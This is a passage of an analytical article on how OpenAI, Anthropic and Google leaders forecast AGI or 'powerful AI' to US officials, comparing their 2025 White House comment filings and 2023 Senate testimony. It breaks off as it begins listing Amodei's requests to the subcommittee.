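# How frontier AI companies forecast powerful AI to governments, and how far officials believed them

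## The forecasts, the companies and the ways they reached officials

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The three discussed here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Their leaders have told governments, in public filings and in private, that AI able to match or outdo people at most intellectual work may be only a few years away. Officials have more reason to act early on electricity supply, chip exports, the testing of dangerous models and the labour market if they believe this forecast. It is hard for them to judge because the people best placed to know are also selling the product.

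### What the forecasts are about

The AI being forecast is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but more precise definitions vary, even within OpenAI. TIME reported in January 2025 that OpenAI has historically defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". VentureBeat (2025) quoted a looser OpenAI definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In his blog post *Three Observations* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said OpenAI generally meant a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields.

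Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a stricter standard. It requires consistent performance across all cognitive tasks, without the odd weak spots of present systems, and the ability to invent. In an interview with the newsletter Big Technology in January 2025, he said that AI can play Go at world-champion level, but asked whether it could have invented Go, or come up with relativity from what Einstein knew at the time.

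Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, avoids the term AGI, which he finds imprecise and loaded with science fiction. He prefers "powerful AI", and he has spelled out what he means by it at some length. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, repeated the definition he had first given in 2024. Powerful AI, on this account:

- is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so that it can, for example, prove unsolved theorems;
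- can use every interface open to a person working remotely, including the internet;
- can go away and work on a task for hours, days or weeks without supervision;
- has no body, but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer;
- runs as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed;
- can set those copies to work separately or together.

Amodei's summary is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". When Anthropic announced its advice to the White House in March 2025, it listed only four properties. It left out the millions of copies and the superhuman speed, and changed "smarter than" a Nobel laureate to "matching or exceeding". A system could therefore meet the definition Anthropic gave the government without meeting Amodei's.

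Superintelligence, the next step after AGI, is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word with a 2014 book. OpenAI's leaders treat AGI and superintelligence as points on one continuum, and Altman expects a long stretch between them.

In a Bloomberg interview published in early January 2025, Altman said that AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. How much this predicts depends on the definition of AGI. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold* reports that he also said in the interview that OpenAI has a five-level scale of progress and that each level has people who would call it AGI. The lowest level is a chatbot, so under the loosest of these definitions his remark is barely a forecast.

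On a strict reading, the same remark looks very bold. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, then its largest backer, reportedly counted AGI as achieved once a system could generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, a figure TIME put at $100 billion. OpenAI did not expect to make any profit before 2029. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, because the contract depended on what a system could earn and left that judgement to OpenAI's board. Altman knew the term was being used in two senses, and added a footnote to *Three Observations* to make clear that his use of "AGI" there changed nothing in the arrangement with Microsoft. An official who heard only "AGI, probably, by January 2029" could not tell which kind of AGI to prepare for.

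### The parts of a forecast

The four things to look for in any of these statements are the capability, the date, the stated confidence, and whether the speaker says something *could* or *will* happen.

A speaker may give the earliest plausible date, a best guess, or a range, and listeners tend to remember the year but forget which kind it was. Some dates are also much vaguer than they sound. Altman wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 days just under fourteen. Counted from the date of Altman's post, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038.

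Confidence is most useful when expressed as a number, because the forecast can then be compared with others and, given enough of them, scored. The largest survey of AI researchers up to the start of 2025, with more than 2,700 participants, gave a 10% chance that AI would outperform humans at most tasks by 2027, assuming that science continued without interruption. The company leaders mostly used words such as "probably" and "confident" instead, so it matters which claim the word applies to. In the September 2024 post, Altman was confident that OpenAI would eventually reach superintelligence, but not about his estimate of a few thousand days, and he said it might take longer.

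If someone says that a certain kind of AI "could" arrive in 2026 and it doesn't, nobody can show that they were wrong, whereas "we expect it in 2026" would have been a failed forecast. Someone who says "could" still implies that the chance is more than negligible, and that may be enough for a government planning against a disaster to act on. But "could" is a much weaker claim than "will", and the difference is easily lost when one person summarises another.

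### What the companies were saying in public by March 2025

Amodei's best-known date comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI might do. He wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but added in the same sentence that it could take much longer, and he gave no latest date. He said that timing deserved an essay of its own and asked readers to assume, for the sake of argument, that powerful AI would come reasonably soon, so the rest of the essay does not depend on the 2026 date.

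Three months later Amodei was more definite. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he told CNBC that AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" would emerge in the "next two or three years", or between early 2027 and early 2028 (Browne, 2025, *AI that can match humans at any task will be here*). In March, Anthropic wrote in the announcement of its White House submission that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and credited the expectation to *Machines of Loving Grace*, though Amodei had made no such prediction in that essay. The new window was also at or before the early end of the range he had given in Davos, though he had described the capability there in different words.

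Altman's statements from the same months are harder to combine into one forecast, because they concern different things. In December, after the "few thousand days" of September, he said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people think and "matter much less". His post "Reflections", published on 5 January 2025, said OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat noted that he gave no timeline for this. He did say that the first AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change what companies produce. The Bloomberg interview, in which he said AGI would "probably" be developed within the presidential term, appeared at almost the same time.

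In that interview Altman also admitted that he had once picked 2025, ten years after OpenAI's founding, as a "totally random" date for AGI. A Bloomberg Opinion column carried by NDTV complained that he had admitted to one arbitrary date and then casually given another. That is a fair criticism of his record, but it doesn't show that the later date was arbitrary too.

Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that Altman had denied rumours that OpenAI had already reached AGI, said that the company would not deploy AGI the following month, and told enthusiasts to cut their expectations a hundredfold. Teasers posted by OpenAI's own employees had partly fuelled the rumours. In *Three Observations*, in February, Altman wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, but he gave no date for AGI. He gave dates only for what AI would let people do. In a decade, he wrote, perhaps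 everyone on earth would be able to accomplish more than the most impactful person of 2025 could, and anyone in 2035 "should" be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined. He also described, without a date, a future software-engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company can do, on tasks of up to a couple of days, but with a lot of supervision and some surprising failures. One such agent would be much less capable than a member of Amodei's country of geniuses, though Altman went on to imagine a million of them.

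Hassabis gave the longest range of the three. In the January interview he said AGI was "probably three to five years away", between early 2028 and early 2030. On 17 March, two days after the White House stopped taking comments, he said at DeepMind's London office that it was five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade* quotes him defining AGI there as a system that can "exhibit all the complicated capabilities that humans can". The reported remarks don't explain the change, and he may have been speaking loosely on one of the two occasions. "Google DeepMind's forecast" from early 2025 could therefore refer to either range.

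The companies had broadly similar technology, but their leaders' forecasts differed by several years. Different definitions may explain some of the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but probably not most of it, because both set a high bar. Hassabis's requires a system that could invent relativity, while Amodei's requires one that is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, can work for weeks at a stretch and runs in millions of copies. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" is, if anything, the easiest of the three to meet, yet Altman's date for it was later than Anthropic's for powerful AI.

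### How a forecast reaches an official

Officials can see companies' blog posts and interviews like anyone else, but companies also address governments directly. The routes differ in who hears the forecast, what record remains and what honesty the law requires. The table covers the United States, where most of the relevant exchanges took place. The "false-statements law" in the last column is section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute.

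| Channel | Who sees or hears it | What survives | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on a request for information (RFI), a formal public call by an agency for written views | Agency staff, then the public | The full text | False-statements law; no oath needed |
| Written testimony, the statement a witness files with a committee | Members of Congress and their staff, then the public | The full text | False-statements law if the hearing belongs to a committee investigation or review; perjury law if the witness swears to it |
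| Oral testimony | Members in the room and anyone watching | A transcript, usually video | The same as for written testimony |
| Written answers to members' questions after a hearing | The members who asked, later the public | Usually the full text, often months afterwards | The same as for written testimony |
| Lobbying meeting | The officials present | Quarterly reports of topics, bodies contacted and money spent, without the words spoken | False-statements law with executive officials; informal talk with members of Congress mostly falls outside it |
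| Closed-door briefing | Invited officials | Slides, emails or notes, if anyone kept them | The same as for a lobbying meeting, unless a committee holds the briefing as part of an inquiry |
| Classified briefing, where the speakers discuss secret government information | Officials with security clearance | Secret records, which the public cannot obtain | The same as for a closed-door briefing |

The false-statements law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully tell the federal government something materially false, even when not under oath. Perjury requires an oath, and congressional committees often take testimony without one. Both offences are easiest to apply to claims about the present or the past, such as a company telling a committee that its newest model passed a certain test, because such claims can be checked.

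A prediction, unlike a claim about existing facts, is not yet true or false when a company makes it, but the company can lie about believing it. A company that says "We expect powerful AI in early 2027" is lying if it privately expects it in 2035, but not if it sincerely expects it in 2027 and turns out to be wrong by a decade. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for securities law in *Omnicare* (2015). It held that a sincerely held opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, although a speaker can still be liable for a false fact contained in the opinion, or for leaving out facts whose absence makes it misleading. That ruling concerns what companies tell investors and doesn't automatically apply to what they tell officials, but in both cases someone would have to prove what the company believed, and a prosecutor would need something like an internal email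 giving a different date. Saying only that powerful AI "could" arrive by a given date is safer still for the company, since almost anyone can sincerely believe that something could happen.

In practice, the law does little to constrain forecasts made through any of these channels. The channels differ mainly in how easily others can scrutinize what a company said. Filed comments and testimony leave an exact record that critics, journalists and rivals can later use against the company. What is said in a private meeting survives only in the memories and notes of the people present, who may have reasons to exaggerate it or play it down. The public record is therefore good evidence of what a company was willing to say openly, but not of what it told a minister in private.

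### The White House request of February 2025

The best-documented occasion when all three companies addressed the US government at once was a request for information. On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan, a national strategy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, then asked for ideas from companies, universities, state and local governments and anyone else interested. The formal notice, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) gave the deadline as 11:59 p.m. on 15 March.

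Responding was voluntary, and each person or organisation could send one response of at most 15 pages. Respondents had to declare that it contained no confidential or business-proprietary information and that the government could reuse it without attribution. OSTP did not ask them to swear to or certify its accuracy. Because of the confidentiality rule, a company whose forecast was based on unreleased models had to make that evidence public or leave it out, and if it was left out, officials reading the response could not see the basis for the forecast date.

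More than 10,000 comments came in, and the White House published them. Just Security compared proposals from respondents including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, think tanks, trade associations and news publishers. Energy, export controls and federal preemption of state AI laws (a national rule overriding the states' own) came up repeatedly.

OSTP asked for "concrete AI policy actions". Its suggested topics included chips, data centres, education, procurement and export controls, and it invited comment on any other relevant AI policy matter. It did not ask when anyone expected AGI, so any company that gave a date in its comment did so by choice.

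## What the three companies wrote to the White House science office in 2025

Only Anthropic gave OSTP a date for powerful AI. It filed ten pages on 6 March 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed on 13 March with fifteen and twelve pages respectively. All three wanted more electricity for data centres, changes to the export rules, faster government purchasing of AI and a federal body able to test advanced models. Their forecasts of what would happen and when differed much more than their requests.

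### Anthropic's date

Anthropic (2025) forecast "powerful AI" in the reduced, four-property sense. The filing contains three statements about when such systems would arrive, and Anthropic's web post announcing it contains a fourth.

| Place | Wording | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filing, page 1 | "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration" | No powerful AI by 20 January 2029 |
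| Filing, page 2 | Powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Only an arrival before late 2026 |
| Filing, page 10 | "We believe that extremely powerful AI technology will be developed during this Administration" | The same as for page 1, if "extremely powerful" means the same thing |
| Web post | "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" | No powerful AI by about the spring of 2027 |

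The statements on pages 1 and 2 of the filing are compatible. Together they put the earliest plausible date in late 2026 and the latest in January 2029, when the presidential term ends. Someone who believed both statements might have had a best guess anywhere in 2027 or 2028.

Anthropic's filing gives "late 2026 or 2027" as the earliest date for powerful AI, while its web post gives "late 2026 or early 2027" as the expected date. The web post's window is also shorter, ending in about March 2027 rather than December. The web post attributes the date to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, whereas the filing only refers readers to the essay for a fuller discussion. Neither text repeats his caveat that powerful AI could take much longer.

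Anthropic was more definite about the date in public than in its filing to the government, which is the reverse of what one might suspect of a company trying to alarm officials. Someone may just have shortened a careful sentence for the web. The filing is still fairly direct, because the unhedged "will be built" is on its first page, where a busy official was most likely to see it, and the "could" comes a page later.

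Anthropic gave OSTP little it could use to check the date. It said that the estimate was based on "current research trajectories" but didn't show any, and it attached no probability. In the web post, Anthropic pointed to its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its programming tool, Claude Code, as further evidence that powerful AI would arrive soon. Better models show that progress was continuing, but they are weak evidence for an arrival in 2027 rather than 2032.

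The evidence for nearer dangers is more specific. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. It said it had found this in its own tests and validated it in voluntary exercises with the US and UK AI safety institutes, although the footnote for those exercises leads to the announcement of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had also tested R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download, and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons even when the questioner's malice was obvious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself was dangerous in this respect, but it worried about later models and expected "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in biology and cybersecurity.

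Many of Anthropic's requests follow from this. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop national security tests for powerful models, and to give the testers access to classified computers. It said developers should have to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks, but the government first needed the means to gather such evidence, so it didn't ask for compulsory testing straight away.

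Anthropic wanted tighter export rules. It asked the administration to control exports of the H20, a chip made for sale to China, and to require anti-smuggling agreements from high-risk countries before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders without review. The rules at the time let a middle tier of countries order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, before review was required.

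The remaining requests concerned the companies' own security against theft, the government's use of AI, and the economy. Anthropic proposed finding every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video and adding AI to the work. It expected that 2025 would "likely mark the beginning" of more visible, large-scale economic effects. It also asked for better Census Bureau questions about AI use and a study of how AI might affect the tax base.

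### Five gigawatts and fifty gigawatts

Anthropic's forecast of electricity demand is the easiest to test in the three filings. The company projected that by 2027, training a single frontier model would require linked computing clusters drawing about five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. It worded this forecast more firmly than its forecast of powerful AI, writing "will require" rather than "could emerge", but gave no source or calculation.

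Anthropic reasoned that several American companies would each need such a cluster, so the country would need "tens of additional gigawatts" within three years, plus more power to run the trained models. It therefore suggested a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for the AI industry by 2027. The target is a request rather than a forecast, so missing it would not mean that Anthropic had predicted wrongly. Fifty gigawatts would supply ten training clusters of the projected size, with nothing left for running the models.

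OpenAI told OSTP later in the year that the United States had added 51 gigawatts of generating capacity of every kind in 2024. Anthropic was therefore asking for about a year's worth of new American capacity to go to one industry in under three years. The task was even larger than this comparison suggests, because capacity figures count a plant's maximum output, which solar and wind farms reach only some of the time.

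The power forecast could also prove right and the forecast of powerful AI wrong, if companies build five-gigawatt clusters and the resulting models still fall well short of a Nobel laureate. The reverse could happen if companies find a way to train with much less power. Still, the five-gigawatt figure shows that Anthropic expected training to keep growing very quickly, and its date for powerful AI presumably depended on that growth.

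### OpenAI's undated AGI and its three scaling claims

Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, wrote in the opening paragraph of the company's submission that America's AI sector "approaches" AGI while the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". The year refers to China's ambition to lead in AI, both here and on page 3, and is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. The submission gives no date or definition for AGI. All four mentions of it are in the first three pages, before the proposals begin.

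OpenAI made three general claims about how AI improves. The first two closely follow Altman's *Three Observations*, published the month before.

OpenAI claimed that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million would then add about as much intelligence as raising it from $1 billion to $10 billion, so steady gains would require exponentially growing spending.

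That would soon become a bad investment unless the gains were worth more and more. OpenAI answered that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If value grew exponentially with I, it would grow as some fixed power of R. If it grows faster than exponentially, it eventually outgrows every fixed power of R, so a large enough investment always pays. The case for unlimited spending therefore depends on the claim about value, which Lehane introduced with "We believe" and gave no evidence for. OpenAI was more confident about the scaling laws behind the logarithm, calling them "incredibly precise". But the best-known scaling laws predict a model's error at tasks such as guessing the next word of a text. Inferring more "intelligence" from a lower error takes a further step, and OpenAI named no unit for measuring intelligence.

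OpenAI claimed that the cost of using a given level of AI capability falls about tenfold every year. As an example, it said the price per token (a word or a piece of one) fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

The example doesn't match the rule that the price falls tenfold a year. If the interval was sixteen months, a 150-fold fall is 150^(12/16), or about 43-fold a year. At tenfold a year, the price would have fallen only about 22-fold in that time. The dates are vague, but even an eighteen-month interval gives 28-fold a year.

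Prices fell faster in the example than under the tenfold rule, so the mismatch doesn't show that tenfold is an exaggeration. OpenAI may have estimated tenfold as a longer average and picked an unusually steep stretch to illustrate it. A more serious problem is that the example doesn't match OpenAI's list prices. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and GPT-4o at $5, a sixfold fall. A drop of around 150-fold fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model released in July 2024, whose prices were 200 times lower than GPT-4's for input and 100 times lower for output. Comparing models of different ability can't establish the price of "a given level" of capability.

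Falling prices are mostly evidence about how widely people will be able to use AI, and give little evidence about when it will gain new abilities.

OpenAI's closest claim to a forecast of AGI was that each improvement takes less calendar time than the last. According to Lehane, computers used to take about 20 years to beat humans at a benchmark (a standard test) after its introduction, then took five, and now take one or two. OpenAI saw "no reason why those advancements will stop in the near future". It didn't list the benchmarks or cite a source.

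Some of this shrinkage would appear even if progress had not sped up, because a benchmark introduced in 2022 cannot have lasted twenty years by 2025, and the average leaves out tests that AI still fails. Progress probably did speed up, but these figures can't show by how much. Beating people at a test is also easier than doing the job the test is meant to represent.

OSTP could not have worked out a date for AGI from the three claims, because OpenAI did not say what level of intelligence counts as AGI or how quickly resources would grow.

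OpenAI (2025) was even vaguer in its web post of the same day, which doesn't mention AGI. In the submission, Lehane wrote of the freedom to "access and benefit from AGI", but the matching sentence in the post has "AI as it advances" instead. Anthropic, by contrast, had hardened its language for the public.

The submission's requests rest almost entirely on competition with China:

- **State laws.** OpenAI counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year. It wanted companies that voluntarily worked with a federal testing body to get protection from state rules on frontier model security, and acknowledged that this would take an act of Congress.
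- **Exports.** It wanted to keep strict controls on China but move more countries into the top tier of buyers and remove the caps on how much computing power each of those countries could import.
- **Copyright.** It asked the government to protect AI companies' ability to train on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers had free access to data and American ones lost the legal defence of fair use, it warned, "the race for AI is effectively over".
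- **Infrastructure.** It proposed tax credits, loans, special zones with faster permits, and a transmission-line programme on the scale of the 1956 highway act.
- **Government use.** It complained that federal security approval for an AI product took 12 to 18 months, against one to three months in the commercial world, and asked for a faster route.

These proposals would make equal sense whether OpenAI expected AGI in 2027 or 2045. Their urgency comes from the claim that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing".

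### Google's single mention

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology Policy’s Request for Information* (2025) mentions AGI once, on page 10 of 12. Google wrote that rapid advances in frontier AI, "including progress toward Artificial General Intelligence", highlighted the need for new federal efforts on American leadership and national security. It didn't define AGI, say when it might arrive, or say how much progress there had been.

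The sentence introduces a set of requests about standards and testing. Google wanted the government to identify which capabilities might threaten national security and to keep its own ability to run voluntary evaluations of frontier models in areas where it has special expertise, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Google also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, under which an American company would work with American evaluators and other countries would accept the result. Google called this "test once, run everywhere". It would be convenient for a company with customers in many countries, whether or not AGI was close.

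By 2026, Google's *Our approach to making AI helpful for everyone*, a page on its public policy site, described AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". That is a lower bar than the one Hassabis had set in January 2025.

The numbers in Google's submission are about computing and power. The computing needed for training had historically doubled every six months, or quadrupled every year, and Google expected the amount needed to run models to rise "by orders of magnitude in the coming years". It cited a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI data centres' power demand would grow by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026. The projection was a year old by then, and Google said only that AI adoption "may" increase electricity needs this much. Anthropic's target was higher, at 50 gigawatts for American AI alone, though over a somewhat later period.

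Google's other requests were typical of a large, established technology company. It asked for transmission and permitting reform, more public research funding, and lighter export rules, because it thought the existing ones put "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. Like OpenAI, it asked for legal room to train on copyrighted material and for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, a similarity SiliconANGLE (2025) noted at the time. Anthropic's filing contains neither request. Google also asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models, and that the government oppose disclosure rules that would expose trade secrets.

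Google complained that AI policymaking had for too long "paid disproportionate attention to the risks". It may have left out a firm date for AGI partly because an official told to expect human-level AI within a few years might well pay more attention to the risks, but this is a guess. Google's blog post about the submission also leaves out AGI.

### The submissions side by side

| | Anthropic, 6 March | OpenAI, 13 March | Google, 13 March |
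|---|---|---|---|
| Capability forecast | Powerful AI, defined by four properties | AGI, undefined | AGI, undefined |
| Date | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest; by January 2029 | None; 2030 is China's target for leading in AI | None |
| Confidence wording | "could emerge as soon as"; "will be built"; "We believe" | The AI sector "approaches" AGI | "progress toward" AGI |
| Wording in the company's web post | "we expect", late 2026 or early 2027 | No mention of AGI | No mention of AGI |
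| Main numbers | 5 GW to train one frontier model by 2027 | Price of a given capability falls tenfold a year | Training compute doubles every six months; nearly 40 GW more AI power demand worldwide, 2024–2026 |
| Testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute; build national security tests | Voluntary partnership, with relief from state rules | Voluntary evaluations; "home government" testing |
| Export controls | Tighten, including on the H20 chip | Strict for China, looser for many other countries | Lighter burden on US cloud providers |
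| Energy | 50 GW for AI by 2027 | Faster permits, new transmission, public finance | Transmission and permitting reform |
| Other main requests | Laboratory security, government adoption, economic data | Preemption of state laws, copyright, government adoption | Preemption of state laws, copyright and patents, government adoption |

The only company that gave OSTP a date for AGI was also the one that wanted stricter rules, but with only three companies that could easily be a coincidence. All three asked for much more electricity, including the two that gave no date.

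### The joint comment and OpenAI's second letter

All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on managing severe risks from advanced AI. Its other members were Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Its *FMF Response* (2025), submitted on 14 March, gives no forecast date and doesn't mention AGI or powerful AI. The Forum described the science of AI safety and security as "still nascent" and asked the government to fund better ways to measure what models can do, to help set international standards, and to build places to test models for national security risks, for instance at Sandia National Laboratories.

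Eight days after Anthropic told OSTP that powerful AI might be less than two years away, its trade body wrote to the same office without saying when powerful AI might arrive. Anthropic's forecast was therefore not an industry position. The omission doesn't show that the members disagreed about timing, because a body speaking for six companies tends to keep to what none of them objects to, and this one works on weapons and cyber risks.

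Lehane (2025), by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to OSTP again on 27 October. This letter, too, gives no date for AGI. The term appears only in the statement of OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The March submission had ended with a version of the mission that used "AI" instead, so little can be inferred from which term the company used. Lehane again gave 2030 as the year by which China meant to lead the world in AI.

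The numerical forecasts in the October letter are about building data centres. According to an internal OpenAI analysis, the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP growth over three years. A study that OpenAI commissioned found that the company's construction plans for the next five years would need about 20% of the country's existing workers in certain skilled trades. Lehane contrasted the 51 gigawatts that the United States had added in 2024 with China's 429, and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts a year. That target was about double the 2024 figure, but it covered the whole country's needs, including the replacement of old power stations, while Anthropic's 50 gigawatts were for AI alone.

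OpenAI also raised preemption again, asking Congress to shield companies that partnered with CAISI from state laws on frontier model safety. It proposed a "Classified Stargate", named after its data-centre programme, in which private investors and the government would build secure data centres for military and intelligence work.

OpenAI was answering a narrower question this time. In September, OSTP had published a notice in the Federal Register (2025) to ask which federal rules and procedures were holding AI back, and a date for AGI would have been off the subject. But OpenAI strayed from the subject elsewhere, for example to propose a strategic reserve of copper, aluminium and other materials, so it could have included a date if it had wanted to.

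### Who wrote the submissions and who read them

OpenAI's head of lobbying and communications signed both of its letters, and no individual signed Anthropic's or Google's. Each company chose its wording for an audience that included its rivals, its customers and the press as well as OSTP.

For the same reason, the submissions are weak evidence of what anyone at the companies believed. Altman told Bloomberg two months before OpenAI's submission that AGI would "probably" arrive during Trump's term. The submission said that AGI was approaching but left out his estimate, which would have been the most useful thing in it for anyone trying to plan. Google's submission also left out Hassabis's January estimate of three to five years. An official who relied on the filings would have known less about these two companies' timelines than someone who read the newspapers. Anthropic did give a date, but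 the version in its filing differed from the one on its website.

It is also hard to know how closely anyone in the government read the comments. NITRD, the federal office that collected them for OSTP, posted them with a disclaimer that they did not represent the government's views. It had removed duplicates, irrelevant submissions and proprietary or sensitive personal information, so someone must at least have screened them. In April 2025 NITRD said in the Federal Register (2025) that the comments would "also be considered" in updating the national plan for AI research. For the autumn round, which drew 793 comments, OSTP said in its Federal Register notice that it would not respond to individual submissions.

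When the Action Plan came out in July, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected what the company had told OSTP. Even where the two match, officials may not have believed Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI in 2027. They could have backed faster permits for power lines because OpenAI and Google had also asked for them, without expecting powerful AI at all.

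## What company witnesses told legislatures on the record

Witnesses from OpenAI and Anthropic testified to Congress well before the White House asked for comments in 2025. Witnesses usually file a prepared statement, read out a shorter version and then answer questions, so readers can compare how much they hedge a forecast in writing and in speech. Anthropic's witnesses tended to sound more certain when speaking than in their written statements.

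### OpenAI asks for licences, May 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) gives no date for AGI and doesn't define it. He used the term only when describing OpenAI's mission and its structure, under which a non-profit controlled the company and would govern any AGI. The closest he came to a forecast was to expect "significant economic impacts from AI in the near-term", including higher productivity and jobs being created, changed and lost. He didn't say how much of each he expected, so almost any outcome would have fitted the forecast.

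Altman predicted little but asked for a lot of government action. He wanted the government to consider requiring a licence or registration to develop and release models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities", but didn't say where the threshold should be or when models might cross it. He also suggested that a broad range of experts should keep the safety standards up to date, and that governments should look into international oversight. At the hearing, he said that government intervention "will be critical" to reduce the risks of increasingly powerful systems (O'Brien, 2023, *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems*). The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) reports that he also proposed a new US or global agency.

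Licensing would have been much heavier regulation than anything OpenAI requested from OSTP in March 2025, when it asked for a voluntary partnership and protection from state rules. By then Altman, its chief executive, was saying publicly that AGI would probably arrive within the presidential term. OpenAI therefore asked for lighter regulation as Altman's timeline became more definite. One would expect the opposite if the company had been using near dates to argue for regulation.

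### Amodei's two to three years, July 2023

Amodei testified to the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023, alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI professors. All three were under oath, so the perjury law applied to their testimony.

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) groups the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Privacy, copyright and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, AI might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it to cause large-scale destruction. Later, people might struggle to control highly autonomous systems, but Amodei gave no date and called such risks "abstract and distant". Fifteen months later he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, so either his estimate had shortened or by "distant" he had meant little more than three years.

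Amodei asked the senators to focus on the risks of the next two to three years, above all in biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that 2023 models could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". He wrote that a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces", but only "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". Two to three years from the hearing meant July 2025 to July 2026.

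Amodei left out the condition about guardrails in his spoken opening, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He kept the two to three years, the "straightforward extrapolation" and the "substantial risk", but then said that this would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. In his written statement, he had said only that it could widen the range of people with the *technical capability* for one. An attentive listener could have inferred the condition, because he also said that Anthropic had put safeguards on its own models and that private action was not enough. But someone who only heard the speech would have come away with a gloomier forecast than someone who read the statement.

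Amodei supported the extrapolation with a rule of thumb. He wrote that the power of an AI system is roughly the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling every year. Multiplying these gives:

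- 2 × √2 × 2, or about 5.7-fold growth a year, at the slow end;
- 5 × 2 × 2, or 20-fold growth a year, at the fast end.

Systems would then be between 32 times (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000 times (three years at the fast rate) as powerful. This range assumes that power is proportional to the inputs. If intelligence instead rises with the logarithm of resources, as OpenAI told OSTP in 2025, even 8,000-fold growth is just under four tenfold steps. In either case, someone would still have to show how much power a model needs to fill the gaps in a weapons recipe, and Amodei did not say.

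The stronger support was presumably in Anthropic's biology study, which he described only "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered any interested senator a private briefing and said that the government officials Anthropic had already briefed all found the results disquieting. Publishing a list of the steps that AI can supply would be risky, but withholding the details meant the subcommittee could not examine in public the evidence for a forecast that gave a timeframe.

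This is still one of the more specific forecasts any company gave Congress, because it specifies a capability and a time frame. But it would be hard to score, because "substantial risk" could mean 10% or 60%, and given the condition about guardrails, a fair test would need a model without them.

Amodei made three requests:

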